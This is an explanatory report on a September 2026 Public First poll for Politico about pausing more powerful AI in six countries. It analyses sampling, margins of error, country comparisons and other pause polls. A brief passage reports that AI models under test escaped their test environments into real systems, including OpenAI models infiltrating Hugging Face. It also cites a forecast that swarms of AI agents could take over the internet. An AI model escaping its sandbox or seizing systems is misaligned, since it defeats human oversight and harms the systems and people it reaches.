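# The September 2026 Public First poll for Politico on pausing more powerful AI in six countries

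## Who was asked, when, and what the question said

In September 2026 the London research firm Public First polled adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada and France for the news organisation Politico. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and that development of more powerful AI should pause to reduce the risks (Pause), or that development should continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits (Continue). Those who chose neither are counted as Undecided. Pause led in all six countries, with roughly half of the answers.

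Public First also asked how great a risk advanced AI poses of destroying humanity, and whether the AI executives who warn of that outcome believe what they say. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of American respondents thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought the executives were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

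Public First does policy research as well as polling, and its staff come from different sides of politics, including think tanks. Its staff page lists a former managing director of the Centre for Policy Studies, a British centre-right think tank, and a chief of staff who is a Labour councillor in London. Politico is a regular client. The firm polled 2,042 British adults for it in February 2026 (Walkden 2026, *New Polling for POLITICO*) and another 2,007 in August. Who commissioned the poll matters a little, because campaign groups commission many polls on AI with a result in mind, whereas a news organisation is tempted to look for a headline.

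### The six samples

The American sample is the best documented. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, larger for subgroups. The Express Tribune published these figures in a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

*Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("They want to slow AI down"; Молотов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Irta-fax, covers all six countries. It gives the same three days of fieldwork, more than two thousand people in each country and the same margin of 2.2 points. The exact sample sizes for the UK, Germany, Spain, Canada and France are unconfirmed, and so is the survey method. An online survey is by far the most likely, since Public First uses that method for Politico in the US and finished six countries in three days.

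The American figures in the six-country set almost certainly come from the same 2,064 people, though neither report states this. The pollster, client, dates and margin of error all match, and so do the answers, where they can be compared. The Express Tribune's American figures, 48% for the Pause option and 31% for the Continue option, lie inside the six-country ranges that Молотов reports, and the lowest Continue share in those ranges, 30.6%, rounds to 31%. On the risk to humanity, the three American answers from moderate upwards add up to 63%, within a six-country range of 55% to 65%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) puts the share of Americans who saw very little or no risk at 22%, which is the bottom of the six-country range. It would also be odd for Politico to commission two separate American samples of two thousand on the same days. There was more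 likely one survey with two write-ups, since Landymore links to an article on Politico's American site and Молотов links to one on its European site.

### How a poll of this kind works

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Harvard Harris Poll (2025) describes its method as "opt-in, web-panel recruitment sampling" and draws on many panels, which reduces the effect of any one panel's quirks. The pollster then sets quotas, which are target numbers for each kind of person, such as women under 35 or people from Scotland. Once a quota is full, the pollster turns away further people of that kind. *Polling methodology*, by Labour Together, a British think tank that runs its own surveys, describes panels, quotas and then weighting as the process most UK pollsters use.

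Weighting corrects imbalances that remain after the quotas. The pollster counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If women over 65 make up 12% of a country's adults but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people. Public First weighted its August poll of British adults by "interlocking age and gender, region and social grade", according to *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026). Social grade is a British classification of households by occupation. "Interlocking" means that the firm matched combinations of age and gender, such as men aged 18 to 24, rather than matching the totals for each trait separately.

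That weighting includes neither education nor past vote. Harvard Harris Poll weights for education, party and ideology where necessary, and a panel that leans toward one party can distort the results of a political question if the lean isn't corrected. The weights Public First used in September are unconfirmed, but the possible effect of a political lean can be estimated for the United States. The Express Tribune reports that 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose the Pause option, against 44% of Donald Trump's voters. If the sample had five points too many Harris voters and five points too few Trump voters, the pause share would be too high by only 5% of the 14-point gap, or 0.7 points.

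The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually move a result. "Usually" normally means 95% of the time, the level that AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) prints beside its figure. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest at *p* = 0.5, and pollsters quote that value for the whole survey. For 2,064 people it is 2.16 points, which rounds to the published 2.2. If Public First calculated the margin for each country's sample this way, a margin of 2.2 and a sample of "more than two thousand" people mean that each sample had between 2,000 and about 2,077 people.

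It also shows that the published margin is probably too small. Weighting makes a sample less precise than its size suggests, because a few heavily weighted people can swing the total. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect, and careful pollsters widen the margin to allow for it. *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026) gives a margin of 4.05 points for 1,000 online respondents. The formula without a design effect gives 3.1, so the implied design effect is about 1.7. AP-NORC reports 4.1 points for 1,036 people, which implies 1.8, while Marquette Law School (2026) reports a design effect of only 1.1 for its July web survey. For a sample of 2,064 people, these values would give a margin between 2.3 and 2.9 points. Public First's margin of 2.2 allows for almost no design effect.

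The single published margin of error also applies to one share at a time, and most of the interesting comparisons involve two. The Lead, which is the pause share minus the continue share, has a wider margin because a person who moves from one answer to the other changes both numbers. In the United States the Lead is 17 points, with a margin of about 3.8 by the simple formula, so sampling chance does not explain why the Pause option came first there. The difference between two countries' pause shares has a margin of about 3 points, again before any allowance for weighting. For a single share within a subgroup, the margin is 4.4 points with 500 respondents and nearly 10 with 100. Fox News (2026) does not show results for subgroups of fewer than 100.

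All of this arithmetic assumes a random sample, and an opt-in panel isn't one. British Social Attitudes does use one. *BSA 43* (Carabat, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes how letters went to a random sample of addresses across the UK, inviting up to two people in each household to answer online or by phone. The pollster therefore knows each address's chance of selection. An adult's chance of taking part in a panel survey depends on whether they ever signed up, which no formula captures. Panel members spend time online and don't mind filling in forms on a screen. That could well affect answers to a question about AI, in a direction that is hard to guess, and weighting by age, gender, region and social grade would only partly correct it. But a panel is faster, and a postal survey could not have measured public opinion in the three days Public First wanted.

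### The week of the fieldwork

The idea of a pause was in the American news four days before Public First began asking about it. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human abilities. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A day later Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

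Coxon's warning came after the two companies each disclosed over the summer that models being tested had broken out of their test environments and got into real computer systems. OpenAI's models had infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks has time to keep up. He forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, might be able to take over the entire internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) sets out the proposals: Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, other companies should do the same,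 and democratic countries should agree on safety standards, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote, "Dario is right." The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya was more critical and read the essay as a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic.

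Amodei asked for slower progress, which is much less than a halt. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote in the essay, and he counted the lost benefits as a real drawback of not building the technology. Neither of Public First's two options would have perfectly fit the views of a respondent who agreed with the whole essay.

President Trump dismissed the warnings on Sunday 13 September, the first day of fieldwork. Speaking to reporters at his golf course in Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. He said "we could put guardrails" but wanted to keep the American lead over China, "because whoever wins AI wins". American public radio reported his remarks that evening in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). People who answered on the Monday or Tuesday could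 have heard both the warnings and the president's reply, while some who answered on the Sunday had heard only the warnings. Few weeks could have had more talk of AI catastrophe, so the answers may have been less settled than they would have been at another time.

### The wording of the two options

Public First's exact question is unconfirmed. What exists in the press is three paraphrases of the two options, one of them in Ukrainian.

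| Report | Pause option | Continue option |
|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune, in English | AI is "good enough", and "development should be paused to reduce risks" | Development should continue because advanced AI "could bring significant benefits" |
| Landymore, in English | AI is now advanced enough "that we should outright pause development" | Continue building powerful AIs "because of their potential benefits" |
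| Молотов, translated from Ukrainian | AI has already reached a sufficient level, so further improvement of the technology needs a pause | Continue work on more powerful models, expecting significant benefits for humanity |

The Express Tribune's wording is probably the closest to the original. It puts "good enough" in quotation marks, and the Ukrainian phrase about a sufficient level seems to translate the same words. "Outright" appears only in Landymore's version and looks like the writer's own emphasis. "For humanity" appears only in the Ukrainian version.

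The three paraphrases agree on the substance. Each option combines a recommendation with a reason for it, so someone who chose the Pause option endorsed, at least nominally, both the claim that AI is already good enough and the case for reducing risk. None of the paraphrases mentions how long a pause would last, who would order it, or whether it would apply to companies in China as well as in the West.

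It is also unconfirmed what sentence introduced the options, whether the question came before or after the one about the destruction of humanity, and whether Public First showed the two options in random order. Respondents could avoid choosing, since 48% and 31% leave 21% of Americans in the Undecided share, but it is unclear whether the screen offered them "don't know", "neither" or both. The meaning of the German, Spanish and French versions also depends on how translators handled "good enough", a faintly grudging English idiom that could be rendered as adequate, sufficient or simply good.

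## The results in each country

The full result is known only for the United States, where Pause led 48% to 31%, according to The Express Tribune. In France, 48.3% chose Pause, according to Levy (2026) in *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel*. The share in France who chose to continue is unconfirmed, as are both shares in the UK, Germany, Spain and Canada.

For those countries, only the lowest and highest shares in the set are available. Молотов puts the pause shares between 45.1% and 50.8% and the continue shares between 30.6% and 39.8%, without saying which country had which. Vesti.az (2026), an Azerbaijani news site, gives the same ranges in *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most people in six countries saw AI as a threat to humanity"), though it describes the Pause option as a slowdown. Both articles took the numbers from Politico,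 so their agreement is only evidence that they copied the numbers correctly.

A range in the table means that the true figure is unconfirmed but must lie within those limits.

| Country | Pause share | Continue share | Undecided share | Lead (points) | Possible rank by pause share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48% | 31% | 21% | 17 | 2nd to 5th |
| France | 48.3% | 30.6–39.8% | 11.9–21.1% | 8.5–17.7 | 2nd to 5th |
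| United Kingdom | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | 9.4–24.3% | 5.3–20.2 | 1st to 6th |
| Germany | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | 9.4–24.3% | 5.3–20.2 | 1st to 6th |
| Spain | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | 9.4–24.3% | 5.3–20.2 | 1st to 6th |
| Canada | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% | 9.4–24.3% | 5.3–20.2 | 1st to 6th |

The limits in the Undecided and Lead columns come from subtraction. For example, the French Undecided share is at most 100 − 48.3 − 30.6 = 21.1%.

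These figures allow only a partial ranking of the six countries by the share of people who support a pause. Neither France nor the United States ranks first or last, so those places go to two of the other four countries. The figures don't show whether France or the United States ranks higher, because the American figure is rounded and could be anywhere from 47.5% to 48.5%.

The United States has a larger Lead than at least one other country. Whichever country had the highest continue share, 39.8%, has a Lead of at most 50.8 − 39.8 = 11 points, while the American Lead is at least 16 points even after allowing for rounding. The United States may well have the largest Lead of the six countries.

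Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, reports that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk of the destruction of humanity, and that only the Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to. The American figure is 63%. The lowest figure among the six countries, 55%, must therefore be from Germany or Spain, and the highest, 65%, is almost certainly from the UK or Canada. It is reasonable to guess that Germany or Spain also had the lowest share choosing a pause, but the guess is weak because many people who see a risk don't choose a pause. Among Americans, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause.

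Americans did stand out in how many thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. The figure was 17% in the United States and, according to Молотов, 12% on average across the six countries, so the other five averaged about 11%. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, gives the remaining American answers in *大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* ("Most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real"): 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. That leaves about 15% who gave no answer.

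### What follows from the ranges alone

The Pause option led in every country by at least 5.3 points, because the lowest pause share was 45.1% and the highest continue share was 39.8%.

The same ranges show that no country had more than a bare majority for a pause. The highest share is 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48.6% to 53%. The shares in the United States, France and the country with the lowest support are all below half, so at most three of the six countries can have had a majority, and the general result is best described as a plurality.

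Leaving out undecided people raises American support for the Pause option from 48% to 61% (48 out of 79). This assumes that undecided people would split the way everyone else did, which nobody knows. The Pause option's lead is fairly robust to that assumption, because the Continue option would overtake it only if it gained more than 19 of the 21 undecided percentage points, or about nine in ten undecided people.

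The continue shares also vary more between countries than the pause shares, with a range of 9.2 points compared with 5.7. In the country where 39.8% wanted to continue, at most 15.1% can have been Undecided, compared with 21% in the United States. The American continue share is either the lowest of the six or within a point of the lowest, which is slightly odd given that American companies make most of the leading models.

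### How uncertain a lead is

The margin on a Lead can be calculated by scoring each respondent +1 for choosing the Pause option, −1 for the Continue option and 0 for neither. The average score is then the Lead, *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the pause share and *p*₂ is the continue share.

The variance of a set of scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Both +1 and −1 become 1 when squared, so the average of the squares is simply *p*₁ + *p*₂. Dividing the variance by the number of respondents, *n*, and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's Lead and the true one:

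√((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*).

For the United States, *p*₁ + *p*₂ is 0.79 and the Lead is 0.17. Subtracting the square of the Lead, 0.0289, from 0.79 gives 0.7611. Dividing this by 2,064 gives 0.000369, whose square root is 0.0192, or 1.92 points. Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives 3.8 points. The American Lead is therefore 17 points, plus or minus 3.8, or between about 13 and 21.

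In the worst case, a country with both the lowest pause share and the highest continue share in the ranges would have a Lead of 5.3 points. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error would be 4.0 points, so even this Lead would be slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce.

Weighting makes the result even closer because it widens the margin of error, which grows with the square root of the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, has a design effect of 1.68, so its margins are about 30% wider than those of a simple random sample of the same size. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, has a margin of 4.2 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.85.

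With these two values, the margin on the American Lead would be 4.9 or 5.1 points instead of 3.8, which makes no important difference. The margin on the worst-case Lead of 5.3 points would be 5.2 or 5.5, just below or just above the Lead itself, so it would be uncertain whether that country's population preferred a pause. That country may not exist, though, because the lowest pause share and the highest continue share could easily come from different countries. The smallest Lead would then be larger than 5.3 points.

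### Whether the countries really differ

Suppose that the populations of two countries had exactly the same opinion. Their samples would still give slightly different pause shares, so the question is whether 50.8% and 45.1% are further apart than chance would explain. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two countries' pause shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their sample sizes, and *p* is the pause share in the combined sample. If the samples are equal in size, *p* is 0.4795 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.2496. With 2,000 respondents per country, the standard error is √(0.2496 × 0.001) = 0.0158, or 1.58 points. The difference is 5.7 points, so *z* is 3.6. With only 1,000 respondents per country, the standard error would be 2.23 points and *z* would be 2.6.

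A value above 1.96 counts as more than chance at the usual 95% level if it comes from a single comparison planned in advance. The comparison of 50.8% with 45.1% was chosen afterwards because it has the largest gap of the 15 possible pairs of countries. If all six populations held identical views, there would still be about a 37% chance that at least one pair would pass 1.96.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 15 pairs, the risk allowed for each is a third of one percent, which raises the threshold for *z* to 2.94. Tukey's range test, which is designed for comparing every pair in a group, gives 2.85, so the threshold is about 2.9 by either method.

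If weighting is ignored, the gap has a *z* of 3.6 and passes the test comfortably. A design effect of 1.68 makes 2,000 people about as informative as 1,190 and lowers *z* to 2.8. A design effect of 1.85 lowers it to about 2.65. The calculation with 1,000 respondents may therefore be the more realistic of the two, even though every country had more than 2,000.

The gap between the highest and lowest pause shares could be due to sampling error if the design effect is above about 1.5, and Public First's is unconfirmed. In its August poll of British adults, the firm weighted by fewer traits than AIPI, which also weights by race, education, past vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. Weighting by fewer traits usually means a smaller design effect. The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in opinion, but a cautious reader could doubt it.

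The smaller gaps between countries are too small to interpret. France is 2.5 points below the highest country and 3.2 above the lowest, and neither gap is large enough to be meaningful, even before accounting for weighting. The same is true of the United States. The poll wouldn't support a headline saying that the French want a pause more than people in some other country.

The countries certainly differ in how many people want development to continue. The gap between 39.8% and 30.6% gives a *z* of 6.1 with 2,000 respondents per country, and about 4.5 with a design effect of 1.85. The share who want a pause may differ only slightly between countries, or conceivably not at all.

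### The American split by 2024 vote

In the United States, the answers varied a good deal with how people had voted in the 2024 presidential election. Landymore gives both shares for each main candidate's supporters.

| 2024 vote | Pause share | Continue share | Undecided share | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | 58% | 28% | 14% | 30 |
| Donald Trump | 44% | 40% | 16% | 4 |

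Sources disagree about what the 40% figure for Trump voters measures. Vesti.az reports it as the share who thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries even if that meant extra risk. Public First did ask about this separately. According to Sputnik, 43% of all Americans would accept falling behind if making AI systems safer required it, and 37% would take risks to keep the lead. Vesti.az most likely confused the two questions, since Landymore gives figures for the Continue option for both groups of voters side by side. It's also possible that 40% of Trump voters gave each answer.

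If Landymore's figures are correct, Trump voters preferred a pause by 4 points. The number of Trump voters Public First surveyed is unconfirmed. If it was 650, the formula for a Lead gives a margin of error of 7.0 points, so chance could easily produce a 4-point gap. AP-NORC's May poll suggests that the actual margin may be even larger. AP-NORC (2026) reports a margin of 5.9 points for a single share among 412 Republicans, which would mean a margin of nearly 11 points on a Lead like this one.

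The exact number of Trump voters in the sample hardly matters. Public First would have needed about 2,010 of them, in a sample of 2,064 people, for a 4-point lead to exceed its margin of error. Because of rounding, the actual lead could be almost 5 points, but that would still require about 1,300 Trump voters. The poll therefore can't show whether Trump's voters prefer a pause. They were close to evenly divided, and the data don't support the claim that "even Trump voters want a pause".

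The evidence for a difference between the two groups of voters is much stronger. With 650 people in each group, the 14-point gap in support for a pause has a margin of error of 5.4 points and a *z* of 5.1, which falls to about 3.8 with AIPI's design effect. The groups were closer on the danger itself. The Express Tribune reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and Landymore adds that the two groups were equally likely to think it almost certain.

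The reports don't give separate results for Americans who voted for someone other than Harris or Trump, or didn't vote, but their answers can be roughly estimated. The Undecided share was 14% among Harris voters, 16% among Trump voters and 21% overall, so it must have been above 21% among everyone else. If Harris and Trump voters were equal in number and together made up 60% to 70% of the sample, between 30% and 35% of the remaining respondents were Undecided. Their Lead would have been about 17 points, the same as the country's.

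Results by party for the other five countries are unconfirmed. Молотов repeats only Politico's general observation that wariness about fast AI development is common among supporters of different parties, especially in Europe and Canada.

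## The view that these publics want a pause

The simplest reading of the result is that people in the six countries want a pause, because they chose that answer. Campaigners for a pause read the poll this way. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, calls a pause on AI development the policy "favored by Americans of all political stripes" and links to Politico's article on the poll. Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that informs people about the dangers of AI.

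In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from his office, Bernie Sanders argues that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", not a handful of technology companies. If he is right, a poll of six countries matters more than a poll of one.

The strongest evidence for this view is that the Pause option came first in all six countries. A single national poll can reflect a local dispute, and Americans had several in September 2026, over data centres, Trump's remarks and Sanders's plans for a bill. These disputes don't easily explain why people in Spain and Canada also put the Pause option first. Chance doesn't explain it either, because if all six populations were evenly divided, the Pause option would come first in every sample only 1 time in 64, and leads as large as these would be much rarer.

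But the same firm asked the same question in all six countries in the same week. If something in the question pushed people toward a pause, it probably did so in every country. Polls by other firms, with different questions, are a better check for such an effect.

### Fear of the technology

Stated support for a pause is easier to believe when people also hold a belief that would justify it. Among the Americans polled, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% saw very little risk or none. In all six countries, at least 55% were in the first group and no more than 33% were in the second.

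Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported similar concern among American adults, with 38% very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% somewhat concerned. The total of 73% is higher than Public First's 63%, perhaps because it is easier to admit to being "somewhat concerned" than to call a risk moderate.

A moderate risk might be enough reason for someone to support a pause. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) quotes William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, as saying that if there is "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon, an entrenched dictatorship or an AI hacker bringing down the economy, "that risk is too great". Lawrence also said that AI could be of tremendous benefit to humanity. Someone who reasons like this accepts the argument in the Continue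 option but still chooses the Pause option.

Some researchers share the fear. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, however.

The Express Tribune reports that about half of the American respondents also thought AI leaders who give such warnings mean them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This matters because these leaders have something to sell, and people who see the warnings as advertising have little reason to act on them.

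People can believe the executives without trusting them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks these leaders sincerely fear their own technology but doesn't trust them to manage it has good reason to want somebody else to stop them. Sanders makes much the same argument when he writes that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".

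The idea that fear explains the preference for a pause is still partly a guess, because the press reports don't show how answers about risk relate to answers about a pause. Only 37% of Americans called the risk significant or almost certain, so at least 11% chose the Pause option without rating the risk that high. At least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause. Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters and more in favor of a pause, which fits the explanation, but this is weak evidence because the two groups differ in so many other ways.

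### Other polls on a pause

Verasight, an American survey company, asked about a pause more than a year before Public First did. Its question described a proposal from "some experts" to temporarily stop work on AI that does most tasks better than people and wait for stronger regulation. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 36% were strongly in favour, more than twice the share who opposed it at all.

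Two months later the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm's report, says that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the share as 64%.

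That survey also supports the idea that fear is the reason. Two-thirds of respondents said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. Of the best-informed group, 79% gave that answer, compared with 48% of the least informed, so the fear doesn't seem to come from ignorance of AI. However, an immediate pause was among the three most popular policies for the least informed group but not for the best informed, who preferred several kinds of regulation.

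The third poll was about the bill that Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% support among likely voters and 63% among Republicans. Krueger's phrase "all political stripes" fits this result better than Public First's, in which Trump's voters were almost evenly divided.

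| Pollster | Sponsor | Fieldwork | Sample | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | 67% | 16% |
| Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% | unconfirmed |
| Data for Progress | unconfirmed | unconfirmed; published 9 September 2026 | more than 1,300 US likely voters | 68% | 25% |
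| Public First | Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 48% | 31% (continue) |

The exact wording of Data for Progress's question is also unconfirmed. The bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years and what the senator's office calls a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules. It is not known whether the question mentioned these penalties. Mentioning them might well have lowered support.

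The dates of the other polls support the view that these publics want a pause. Public First did its fieldwork in a week of alarming news, so its result could have been a passing reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay. The two polls from 2025 were too early to be affected by either event. The Data for Progress poll was probably affected little or not at all, since it came out only a day after Coxon's posts and most of its respondents had presumably answered before them.

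Later American polls also support this view, though less directly. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Someone can oppose superintelligence and still want today's models to improve, so the 58% is weaker evidence for a pause than it seems.

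Krueger cites another poll, reported by CNBC on 24 October, with a more demanding question. Most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, supported American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, despite Chinese competition. The sample, the sponsor and the overall percentage are unconfirmed. If the result is accurate, it answers a common objection to Public First's question, which apparently did not mention China. When Public First asked separately about falling behind other countries, the result was closer, 43% to 37% in favour of safety.

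All these polls are American. No comparable poll from October, November or early December appears to exist for the UK, Germany, Spain, Canada or France, so the evidence that people in those five countries want a pause comes mostly from one question by one pollster. In the United States, several firms have found more people for a pause than against it.

### Who paid for the polls

A sceptic could reply that people with a stake in the answer paid for much of this polling. Sponsors choose the question and the alternatives, and they can usually decide whether to publish.

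*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores. The AI industry had opposed Bores in his failed campaign for Congress. Voters of both parties agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would probably choose the billionaires, whatever they thought about AI.

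The Future of Life Institute's survey was more careful than that. Respondents read that supporters of advanced AI expect great benefits and that critics warn of serious risks, and they rated a list of each. They also read, probably before the question about a pause, that many researchers think AI could go from matching experts to far exceeding them within "months or even weeks". Each statement may be fair, but a long introduction to superhuman AI isn't a neutral setting for a question about stopping it.

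Politico has no such stake. A news organisation wants a striking number, but a finding that people want AI companies to race ahead would have been at least as striking that week. Public First still found the Pause option ahead by 17 points in the United States, which is good evidence that sponsors with a cause did not simply create the preference.

However, the lead is much smaller than in the other polls. Data for Progress found a lead of 43 points, and Verasight found one of about 50. The form of the question is a likelier explanation than the sponsors' interests. Verasight asked people to support or oppose one proposal, while Public First presented a pause and continued development as alternatives, with a reason for each. Verasight also had no obvious interest in a pause, since it sells survey research and paid for the survey itself, yet it found the largest lead. Politico's neutrality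 doesn't show that Public First's question was a good one, since a neutral sponsor can still approve a poor question.

### Polls as a political argument

Campaigners were using polls to press American politicians well before September. In an April 2026 memo, Public Citizen warned lawmakers who side with the AI industry that they are "on the wrong side of public opinion". It listed dozens of poll results, most of them about regulation rather than a pause. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* quotes Sanders as writing that "it's time Congress listened to the American people". He pointed to polls showing that 70% think AI is moving too fast and 97% want rules on AI safety, though neither figure measures support for a pause.

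In August, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it and about half did not reply, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel answered, "A pause is fine — but then what?" The progressive pollster Adam Carlson thought the party was making a "big strategic error" by leaving the issue to others.

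By November some Democrats had moved towards supporting a pause. Krueger reports that after the midterm elections Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, said a pause on advanced AI development needed to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". Krueger also counts the election results as evidence that the public wants a pause, since 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry. Those results were a political defeat for the companies, but voters can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having an opinion about more powerful AI.

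The people who cite these polls also want different things. Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" and an end to the production of chips for training AI. Sanders and Casar would lift their pause on advanced AI once the new agency had its rules. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wants to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place" (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). A respondent who agreed with any of them could reasonably have chosen the Pause option.

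## The view that they want rules and a slower pace, not a halt

A common position, close to the one in Amodei's essay, is that AI development should continue, but more slowly and under binding rules. Public First did not offer this as one of its two options, so the 48% of Americans who chose the Pause option may include many who wanted something milder.

The most direct evidence for this view comes from a poll published on 18 September, three days after Public First finished polling. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The headline result suggests that respondents could choose between slowing and stopping, which Public First's respondents could not. But the exact options, the share who chose each, the sample and the interview dates are unconfirmed. The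 result shows that slowing down was more popular than stopping, but not whether, for example, 45% or 75% of respondents chose it.

### What happens when the middle option is missing

Suppose 20% of a country's people want to halt AI development, 60% want it slower and regulated, 10% want full speed and 10% have no opinion. A poll that offers all four answers will show a clear majority for slower, regulated development. If the poll leaves that answer out, the 60% have to choose another. If 28 of those 60 points go to a pause, 21 to continuing and 11 to "don't know", the published result is 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing and 21% undecided. Public First found the same figures in the United States.

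A country where 48% want a halt, 31% want full speed and nobody wants anything in between would produce the same three numbers. In general, the pause share is

*h* + *a* × *m*,

where *h* is the share of people whose first choice is a halt, *m* is the share whose first choice is the middle option, and *a* is the fraction of the middle group who pick the pause when they can't have what they want. Public First measured only the total. A bigger sample would not help, because it would measure the same total more precisely.

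Many people take a middle answer when a survey offers one. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI. In one of them, a recent Pew Research Center survey, 37% took the middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American research group, asked a similar question in its June 2026 poll of likely voters, but its midpoint was the less inviting "totally neutral". AIPI reported that only 19% chose it, while 56% were concerned, a little above Pew's share, and 18% were excited, twice Pew's share. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that when fewer people choose the middle option, the less popular side can gain at least as much as the more popular one. The missing option in Public First's question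 could therefore have inflated the Continue share as well as the Pause share.

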